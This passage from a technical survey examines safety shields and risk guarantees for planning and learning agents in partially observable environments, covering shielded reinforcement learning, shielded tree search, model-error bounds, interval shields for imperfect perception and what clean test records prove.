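Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems of the kind used for computing winning regions, including Refuel, Evade and Obstacle. Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. Their main results are for REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network after each complete run. The table gives the number of violations in 5,000 runs, averaged over the six problems, with at most one per run.

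| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent had an accident in 63% of its training runs. The zeros in the second row follow from the theorem, because the shields came from models with the correct transitions. They confirm that the software works, but not that a designer could supply such a model for a real robot.

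In the last two rows, the agent trained with a shield for the first 1,000 runs. Fading the shield out means applying it with decreasing probability, so the agent gradually experiences the penalties for actions that the shield used to block. Even with fading, there were five violations, although Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield. The agent has no safety guarantee once the shield is off, and they acknowledge later in the paper that fading cannot prevent violations completely.

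Shields also sped up learning, because runs that would have ended in a crash continued long enough to earn a reward. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In one unshielded run, a learning agent rated moving south at 784 and west at 733, although one of its possible positions was close to a trap with a penalty of 1,000. It went south twice and hit the trap.

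Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input also helped, though less than the shield did. Without this input, a shielded agent needed roughly 2,000 runs to start doing well in Obstacle. Even an unshielded agent that received the observation, the support and the list of safe actions did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

In Evade, the shield made little difference to the reward. Many of the moves it blocked had a very low probability of causing a collision, so they rarely reduced an unshielded agent's reward, and the agent often had an equally good alternative.

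### Shields in a tree search

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, a tree search that represents beliefs by sampled states, or particles. In the paper's opening example, a robot on a grid overshoots by one cell in 20% of its moves. When the robot may be in the second or third cell of the top row, moving east could take it to the fifth cell, which has an obstacle, so the shield has to block that move.

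The shield can be applied by pruning before the search or by backtracking during it. With pruning, the planner simulates each action once from every particle, checks the resulting supports and removes unsafe actions from the root of the tree. It still simulates unsafe actions deeper in the tree, so it may head for a shortcut that the shield will block when the robot gets there. With backtracking, the planner checks every simulated step and removes an action from the tree as soon as one of its outcomes falls outside the winning region, so the estimated rewards come from futures that the shield would allow.

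The table gives the average return over ten runs, with 40,000 simulations per decision. Reaching the goal was worth 1,000. "Central" means one shield for the whole problem, and "factored" means one for each part. A dash means computing the winning region took more than an hour.

| Problem | Hidden states | No shield | Central, pruning | Central, backtracking | Factored, pruning | Factored, backtracking |
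|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

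Backtracking had higher returns than pruning in every row, often by hundreds of points. A return of about −260 suggests that almost no runs reached the goal. The comparison between central and factored shields is less certain because each average is over ten runs, so a single run that misses the goal lowers it by 100 or more.

None of the shielded runs entered an unsafe state, while the unshielded planner did so in every problem. But the unshielded planner had little incentive to avoid unsafe states. In Obstacle, the penalty for a collision was only 5, and a higher penalty would probably have reduced its collisions.

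Sheng and colleagues describe the added search time as negligible. That is fair in absolute terms, since no shielded method took more than about 1.4 seconds per decision. But in the 9 × 9 Obstacle problem, central backtracking more than doubled the time, from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds. In Refuel, backtracking was faster than searching without a shield, because removing branches made the tree smaller.

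### One shield or several

Factored shields handled the problems on which the central shield timed out. For a building with four rooms, Sheng and colleagues first compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal. The winning cells at that room's entrances then become the goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the process repeats until every room is covered.

Factored shields can miss safe behaviour that crosses a boundary between subproblems more than once. In one example, a robot has just entered a room and stands between obstacles, so its only safe move is back west into the previous room. It can then move east again, which may return it to the same cell or take it one cell further, from where it can reach the goal. A central shield counts the first cell as winning because the robot can keep trying until it succeeds. With factored shields, that cell counts as winning only if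 the cells in the previous room do, and those count only if it does, so the method counts none of them as winning.

Carr and colleagues (2025) build a compositional shield by computing a sub-shield for each part of the problem and allowing only the actions that every relevant sub-shield allows. This reduced the computing time for a 10 × 10 Obstacle grid from 598 to 55 seconds. A 16 × 16 Intercept problem with 49,235 states took 4,601 seconds, while a central shield exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds. Their claim that the method handles problems a hundred times larger is hard to confirm from these results. The Intercept problem is only about five times as large as the largest problem solved with a central shield, which had 10,368 states. They also solved a larger Evade problem, but could not count the states of its full model within the limit.

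During learning, agents with sub-shields reached the goal in 75% of runs, agents with a central shield in 90%, and unshielded agents in 25%. After learning, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs and unshielded agents in 40%.

Sub-shields can also block every action together even though each allows some. If the robot may be in either of two quadrants, and one sub-shield allows only north and the other only south, no action is left. Splitting a shield among several agents causes a similar loss. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separate shields for agents that don't communicate generally exclude some joint actions that are safe only if the agents coordinate.

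### When the shield blocks every action

A filter that blocks every action satisfies the formal definition of a shield, so designers also need to know that some action will be available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns models with uncertain probabilities, calls a shield non-blocking if the agent has an allowed action at every step.

*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) combines POMCP with an exact shield for agents that use up a resource, such as battery charge, and can refill it only in certain states. It proves that a safe policy that reaches the goal exists if and only if the shield allows at least one action before the first step. If the shield allows none, the designer knows that the robot needs a better sensor, a larger battery or a weaker requirement. With an incomplete winning region, such as one from factored shields, the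 shield may allow no action even though such a policy exists.

With learned perception, a shield may block every action even when the agent could usually continue safely, as the support-based shield did in the TaxiNet taxiing problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a shield that doesn't require a precise model of the sensor. The perception system returns a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield allows or blocks actions based on this set. When Scarbro and Mangal tested this method at its most cautious setting on TaxiNet, 85.5% of runs got stuck and 12.5% failed.

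Their own shields allow an action if the states in which it is safe have a total probability of at least β under the belief. In the problems they tested, this keeps the agent safe for H steps with probability at least βᴴ, provided the model is right. At β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the bound is only 36%. In TaxiNet with these settings, 66% of runs avoided failure, though some of those got stuck. In their version of Obstacle, the support-based shield stopped almost every run. Their most cautious shield stopped about 80% of runs, and 6% of runs failed.

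Allowing some risk also makes it harder to say what a shield should block. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that shields with a positive risk limit cannot keep both the strong safety guarantee of classical shields and the guarantee that they block no more than necessary. In the earlier problem with two gambles, for example, a shield that allows both gambles can let the policy exceed the risk cap, and a shield that blocks one excludes a policy that meets the cap. When no risk is allowed, the shield can check each action separately.

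### Safe agents that make no progress

A shield blocks actions but can't make the agent choose a useful one. For example, a rover on the plateau can survey forever without breaking any rule. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield for a reach-avoid requirement reaches the goal with probability 1 if its policy is fair. A policy is fair if, in any state the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy that gives each allowed action some fixed positive probability is fair.

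Sheng and colleagues write that an agent is guaranteed to reach the goal if it stays in a productive winning region. This claim is too strong, as the surveying rover shows. POMCP takes the action with the highest estimated reward, so its policy need not be fair, and the negative returns under pruning in Refuel show that it can stay safe for a whole run without reaching the goal.

Even a fair policy may take arbitrarily long to reach the goal. In Evade, a random agent with a shield reached the goal in only 8% of runs. In Refuel, the shield makes the rover turn back and recharge whenever it might run out of energy, and the rover may need several attempts before its moves carry it far enough. When Carr and colleagues limited runs to about 13 steps, an unshielded agent did better by risking an empty battery. If the mission has a deadline, a designer can instead compute a shield for reaching the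 goal within a fixed number of steps, though fewer starting positions will then be winning.

### Particles that lose rare states

The guarantee requires the shield to use the full belief support, but Sheng and colleagues take the support from POMCP's particles, which may include only some of the possible states. A state with probability p is missing from n independent particles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 10,000 particles they use, a state with probability 1 in 10,000 is missing 37% of the time.

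These errors always make the shield more permissive. The particles form a subset of the true support, and a subset can be winning when the full support is losing. In the original tunnel problem, rocks are very unlikely but still possible after ten "clear" readings. About 99% of the time, 10,000 particles would all show a clear tunnel, and the shield would let the rover in.

Rare outcomes of actions cause the same problem. Pruning before the search simulates only one outcome per particle, so it can miss an unlikely slip even if the particles include every possible state. Adding particles only reduces the probability of an error, though Sheng and colleagues say that a sufficiently large set can offer safety guarantees. They acknowledge that particles may miss unsafe states when the planner prunes before the search. They describe backtracking as safe without this caveat, although it also relies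 on sampled states.

Their experiments are not sensitive enough to settle the question. The shielded methods completed 300 runs in total without entering an unsafe state, which is compatible with an average risk of up to about 1% per run. In the opening example, the robot overshoots on a fifth of its moves, so 10,000 particles would almost always include an overshoot.

Adding particles during the mission doesn't restore the guarantee either. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) describes particle reinvigoration, in which POMCP generates new particles when it needs them, but these may not include the missing state.

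A designer can avoid the problem by tracking the support separately, as the 2022 shields of Carr and colleagues do, and using the particles only to estimate reward. This requires a list of all possible transitions and observations, whereas POMCP alone needs only a simulator. For continuous states, where no such list exists, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* describes a method that keeps a selected group of particles safe and sets the group's size using a statistical correction for the limited sample. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability, so it is a form of chance constraint.

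## What each guarantee needs from the model and the belief

Planners calculate expected costs, risks and winning regions from the designer's model, so their guarantees depend on the model being right. But designers usually have to estimate how often wheels slip or sensors misread the terrain. Small errors in these estimates can add a lot of risk over a long mission. These errors don't affect a guarantee of zero risk unless the model leaves out something that can happen.

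### How errors add up over a mission

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's joint distribution over the next state and observation is within ε of the true one in total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a sensor is right 75% of the time in reality and 80% of the time in the model, the distance is 0.05.

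To see the effect on a whole mission, imagine one run in the model and one in the real world, with their random draws linked so that the two runs match as often as possible. While they match, the agent has the same history in both and takes the same action. The next state and observation then differ with probability at most ε. Over H steps, the runs therefore differ at some point with probability at most Hε. Only runs that differ can disagree about whether there was a violation, so

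| P(violation in reality) − P(violation in the model) | ≤ Hε

With a cap of Δ = 0.05, an error of ε = 0.001 and H = 100 steps, the true risk can be as high as 0.15. The designer can't correct for this by planning with a lower cap, because Hε is 0.1, which already exceeds 0.05. If ε were 0.0001, a cap of 0.04 would keep the true risk within 0.05.

The bound is close to the worst case. An unmodelled hazard that damages the rover with probability 0.001 at every step causes damage in 9.5% of otherwise safe 100-step missions. The bound also holds when the agent's beliefs are mistaken. An agent with a wrong model misinterprets its readings, but its policy is still a fixed rule for choosing an action after each history, and the argument assumes only that both runs use the same rule.

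Many errors do less harm than the bound allows. If the rover's sensor is right 75% of the time instead of 80%, entering tunnel A after a "clear" reading has a risk of 0.125 instead of 0.1. The increase is half of ε, because a misreading leads to damage only when there are rocks. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a version of the bound that averages the errors over the states the policy visits, so a poor model of a tunnel the rover never enters does no harm.

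It takes a lot of data to reduce ε to 0.001. Estimating a sensor accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 0.001 requires 160,000 readings of known terrain.

### The effect on a discounted budget

The same linked runs give a bound for expected cost. By step t they have differed with probability at most tε, and their costs at that step can then differ by at most C_max, the highest cost of a single step. The difference in expected discounted cost is therefore at most

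Σₜ γᵗ tε C_max = γεC_max / (1 − γ)²

For visible states, this result is called the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it with a distance that is twice the total variation, which gives the same expression.

At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.38 C_max. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy planned for a budget of 0.05 could therefore have a true expected cost of 0.43. At γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 9.9 C_max. The bounds are large because a run that has gone wrong may incur the highest cost at every later step. If the cost can occur only once, the bound falls to γεC_max / (1 − γ), which is 0.019 C_max at γ = 0.95.

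*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tighter bound and shows that the classic one is its linear approximation for small errors. The classic bound is useless when errors are large. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, it allows a difference of 38 C_max, although no run can have a total cost above 20 C_max.

### Why zero risk depends on what is possible

A guarantee of zero risk depends only on which events are possible, so it still holds when the probabilities change, as long as no impossible event becomes possible. For example, a policy with zero risk would still have zero risk if the rover's wheels slipped in 60% of attempts instead of 1%.

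Carr and colleagues argue that this suits many real systems. Building a precise model takes large amounts of data or expert knowledge, but people often know the limitations that cause the uncertainty, such as how far a robot can slide.

Wrongly ruling out a single event is enough to break the guarantee. The Hε bound then limits the risk. Over 100 steps, the risk is at most 0.0001 if the missing event has a one-in-a-million probability per step, but it can be almost 0.1 if that probability is one in a thousand. The designer believes the risk is zero, but the policy satisfies only a chance constraint with an unknown cap.

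The agent can detect the omission if it receives an observation that its model rules out, because Bayes' rule then divides by zero and the belief support becomes empty. The designer must specify a fallback for this case, such as having the agent stop. But if a survey identifies the wrong tunnel as rocky, the agent detects nothing, because its model allows either result.

Planning with ranges of probabilities doesn't necessarily protect against transitions missing from the model. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) gives each transition either an interval of possible probabilities or a probability of exactly zero, and minimises the worst-case expected cost over the intervals. This protects against misjudged probabilities, but not against a possible transition being wrongly assigned zero.

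### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

Designers often don't know ε. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished policy and calculates how far the observation probabilities can deviate before the policy's value falls below a required level. The paper sets this level for reward, but a designer can treat cost as negative reward.

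For example, suppose the rover enters tunnel A only after a "clear" reading, and its expected cost must stay below 1.5. The cost reaches that limit if sensor accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. The designer can then judge whether wear or dust could plausibly reduce accuracy by that much.

Kraske and colleagues consider deviations that stay fixed for the whole mission, like a badly calibrated camera, and deviations that may change with the history, so that the worst case can differ at each point. A larger permitted deviation never improves the worst case, so their algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. For policies in the form of finite-state controllers, this takes polynomial time for changing deviations and up to exponential time for fixed ones. The changing case is easier because the algorithm can choose the worst deviation for each controller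 node separately. Its answer is also conservative for a fixed deviation, which is a special case of a changing one. They report results for problems with tens of thousands of states.

### Shields for a range of sensor errors

Scarbro and Mangal build uncertainty about the sensor into the shield itself. They assume that the designer knows how actions change the state but has to estimate a neural network's errors from labelled data. Their method works as follows:

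1. For each true state and each possible output, the designer counts how often the network gives that output and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability. These intervals achieve at least their stated confidence at any sample size.
2. During the mission, the shield tracks a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each hidden state. Together, the limits cover every belief consistent with the history and the intervals.
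3. A simpler shield lists the safe actions for each visible state. The new shield allows an action only if the states where it is safe have a total probability of at least β, even under the least favourable belief within the limits.

Suppose the data show only that the rover's sensor is right between 70% and 90% of the time in either kind of terrain. After one "clear" reading, the probability that tunnel A is clear lies between 0.7 and 0.9. With β = 0.75, the shield keeps the rover out, whereas a shield built for an accuracy of 80% would let it in. After a second "clear" reading, the range is 0.84 to 0.99, and the rover may enter.

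The exact set of possible beliefs is too complicated to track because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal use linear programs to compute bounds that enclose it. The enclosed region also contains beliefs that can't occur, so the shield may block more actions than necessary, but it never allows an action that a shield using the exact set would block.

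The confidence level of the resulting safety guarantee is the probability that every interval contains the true value. TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing problem, has 16 states and 16 outputs, so it has 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them together, the simplest correction reduces each interval's allowed chance of error from 5% to 0.02%. If 200 images of one position never produce a particular wrong output, this correction raises the upper limit on that error's probability from 1.8% to 4.5%.

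Besides TaxiNet, Obstacle and the pole on a cart, Scarbro and Mangal tested the shields on a version of Refuel in which the agent can't directly observe whether it has run out of energy. The table compares their interval shield with a shield that tracks a single belief using the estimated error rates. Each shield uses the β that gave it the fewest failures, and each figure comes from 200 runs. "Adversarial" means an optimiser chose harmful error rates within the intervals.

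| Problem and error rates | One belief: failed | One belief: stuck | Interval shield: failed | Interval shield: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random | 35.5% | 15.5% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| TaxiNet, adversarial | 37.5% | 14% | 27% | 34.5% |
| Obstacle, random | 16% | 52% | 6% | 80% |
| Obstacle, adversarial | 12% | 56% | 8% | 78% |

The interval shield had fewer failures in every row, but more of its runs got stuck. In Obstacle with random error rates, only 14% of its runs finished safely, compared with 32% for the simpler shield. It was also two to five orders of magnitude slower than the simplest shields and too slow to use on the pole and Refuel problems.

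The support-based shield correctly found no winning region on TaxiNet, since no policy has zero risk in that model. The interval shield is more useful on TaxiNet only because its goal is weaker. The two couldn't be compared on Refuel because there were too many supports to compute.

Scarbro and Mangal built the support-based shield from estimated error rates. The shield would have been even stricter if they had used the intervals. The rate of an error that never appears in the data still has an upper limit above zero, so every output would be possible in every state, and no reading could remove a state from the support. To rule out an observation, a designer needs to know how the sensor works, because data alone can't show that an error is impossible.

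The intervals bound the error rates in each state separately, so they stay valid if a new policy visits some states more often than the old one. They don't cover changes in the error rates themselves. If all the labelled images come from sunny days and the aircraft taxis in fog, the true error rates may lie outside the intervals, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Policies learned from data

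An agent can also learn a policy from its own runs instead of planning with a complete model. Guarantees for such agents may cover violations during training, the final policy, or only an average over training.

A support-based shield prevents violations during and after training, as long as it stays on and the designer knows in advance which transitions and observations are possible.

For agents that can see the state, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, the policy its algorithm returns after learning is nearly optimal and exceeds the expected-cost budget by at most a chosen margin. A stricter version allows no excess in expected cost, though individual runs may still cost more than the budget. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the stricter version's bound on the number of training runs is larger by a factor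 of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps in a run and ζ measures how far below the budget a policy's expected cost can get. For 20 steps and ζ = 0.5, the factor is 1,600.

The guarantees are weaker when states are hidden. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* claims the first bounds on both lost reward and excess cost after a finite amount of learning in a C-POMDP. Its algorithm alternately updates the policy and a Lagrange multiplier, and the bounds apply to the average over all the policies it produces, so any single policy, including the last, may exceed the budget. For instance, if half the policies had zero cost and the other half cost twice the budget, the average would be within the budget. A designer can use the result by drawing one of the policies at random before each mission, as the paper does in its tests.

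The agent in this method remembers only a window of its latest actions and observations. The theory assumes that older evidence soon stops mattering, which means that each new action and observation must shrink the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fraction κ. If the window contains l actions and each step's cost is at most 1, the error in expected cost is then at most

2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

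The experiments use a discount factor of 0.9. At that value, even with κ = 0.5, a window of four actions gives a bound of 12.5, above the highest possible total cost of 10. Reducing the bound below 0.1 would take a window of eleven actions. The paper's test grid has four possible actions and five possible observations, so there are about 10¹⁵ windows of that length, far too many for the algorithm's tables.

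In the tunnel problem, the assumption fails altogether because the terrain never changes. Suppose the rover gets ten "rocky" readings followed by four "clear" ones. Based on the full history, the odds of a clear tunnel are 1 to 4,096. If the rover remembers only the last four readings, it calculates the odds as 256 to 1 and drives in.

In the paper's grid problem, the budget was 0.692. The true expected cost exceeded it by 0.237 with a window of four actions and by 0.682 with no memory of earlier steps. Training with a lower budget reduced the true cost but also the reward. In the main experiments, the algorithm used the model to evaluate its policies exactly. Estimating their values from sampled runs generally added error.

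For larger problems, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, train neural networks in simulators that record the true state. The parts of the network that predict costs and evaluate the policy use this state during training, but the trained agent acts only on observations. In two sets of simulated tasks, the method was safer and earned more reward than existing safe learning methods. It handles the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, and the paper's main theorem doesn't bound violations.

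The paper also concludes from this theorem that C-POMDPs underestimate future risk, but this doesn't follow. The theorem compares the highest values achievable with and without observing the state, and the paper applies the same comparison to costs. For a fixed policy and a correct belief, the expected cost is exact. A rover that always enters tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 whether or not the program evaluating its policy can observe the rocks. Access to the true state may still make that cost easier to learn, which would explain the better results.

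### What a clean test record proves

A designer can also check a finished policy by running it and counting violations. The calculation that required 2,995 clean runs for a risk of 0.1% also works in reverse. After n independent runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the true risk p is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no violations, they support a risk limit of 1%. With one violation in n runs, the upper bound on the risk is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. No number of clean runs can reduce the bound to zero, so tests can refute an almost-sure guarantee but cannot confirm it.

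The test also has to record what really happened. If the rover has no damage sensor and nobody inspects it afterwards, 300 missions without a report of damage are not evidence of safety. If inspectors find only half of all damaged wheels, 300 clean inspections support a limit of 2%, not 1%. The agent's belief can't replace the inspection, because it comes from the model under test. If that model overstates the accuracy of the rover's sensor, the belief will also overstate the safety of past missions.

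A simulator records the true state, so it can reveal planning errors such as CALP's overshoot of its budget, the excess cost of a CC-POMCP search that stops before it converges, failures after Moss and colleagues' planner raises its threshold, and accidents due to lost particles. But the simulator draws its runs from the designer's model, so it can't reveal errors in that model. Finding those requires real missions or labelled data from real sensors.

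Real missions must also be independent and resemble the ones the guarantee covers. Driving through the same tunnel 300 times without damage shows little about a policy for unknown caves, because that tunnel may have no rocks. If the designer changes the policy after a failure, the count has to start again.

Testing whether a policy meets an expected-cost budget requires an estimate of its average cost with a margin for error. *Finite-Time Guarantees* simulated 50,000 runs of a reference policy to check it against a budget of 0.692. The average cost was 0.684, and adding 1.96 standard errors gave 0.688, which is within the budget. With only 1,000 runs, the same average plus its margin would have been about 0.71, too high to confirm that the policy met the budget.

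Rare, large costs can make this margin misleading, just as they distort estimates of the average over the worst runs. If the sample contains none of them, both the estimated average cost and its standard error are too low.
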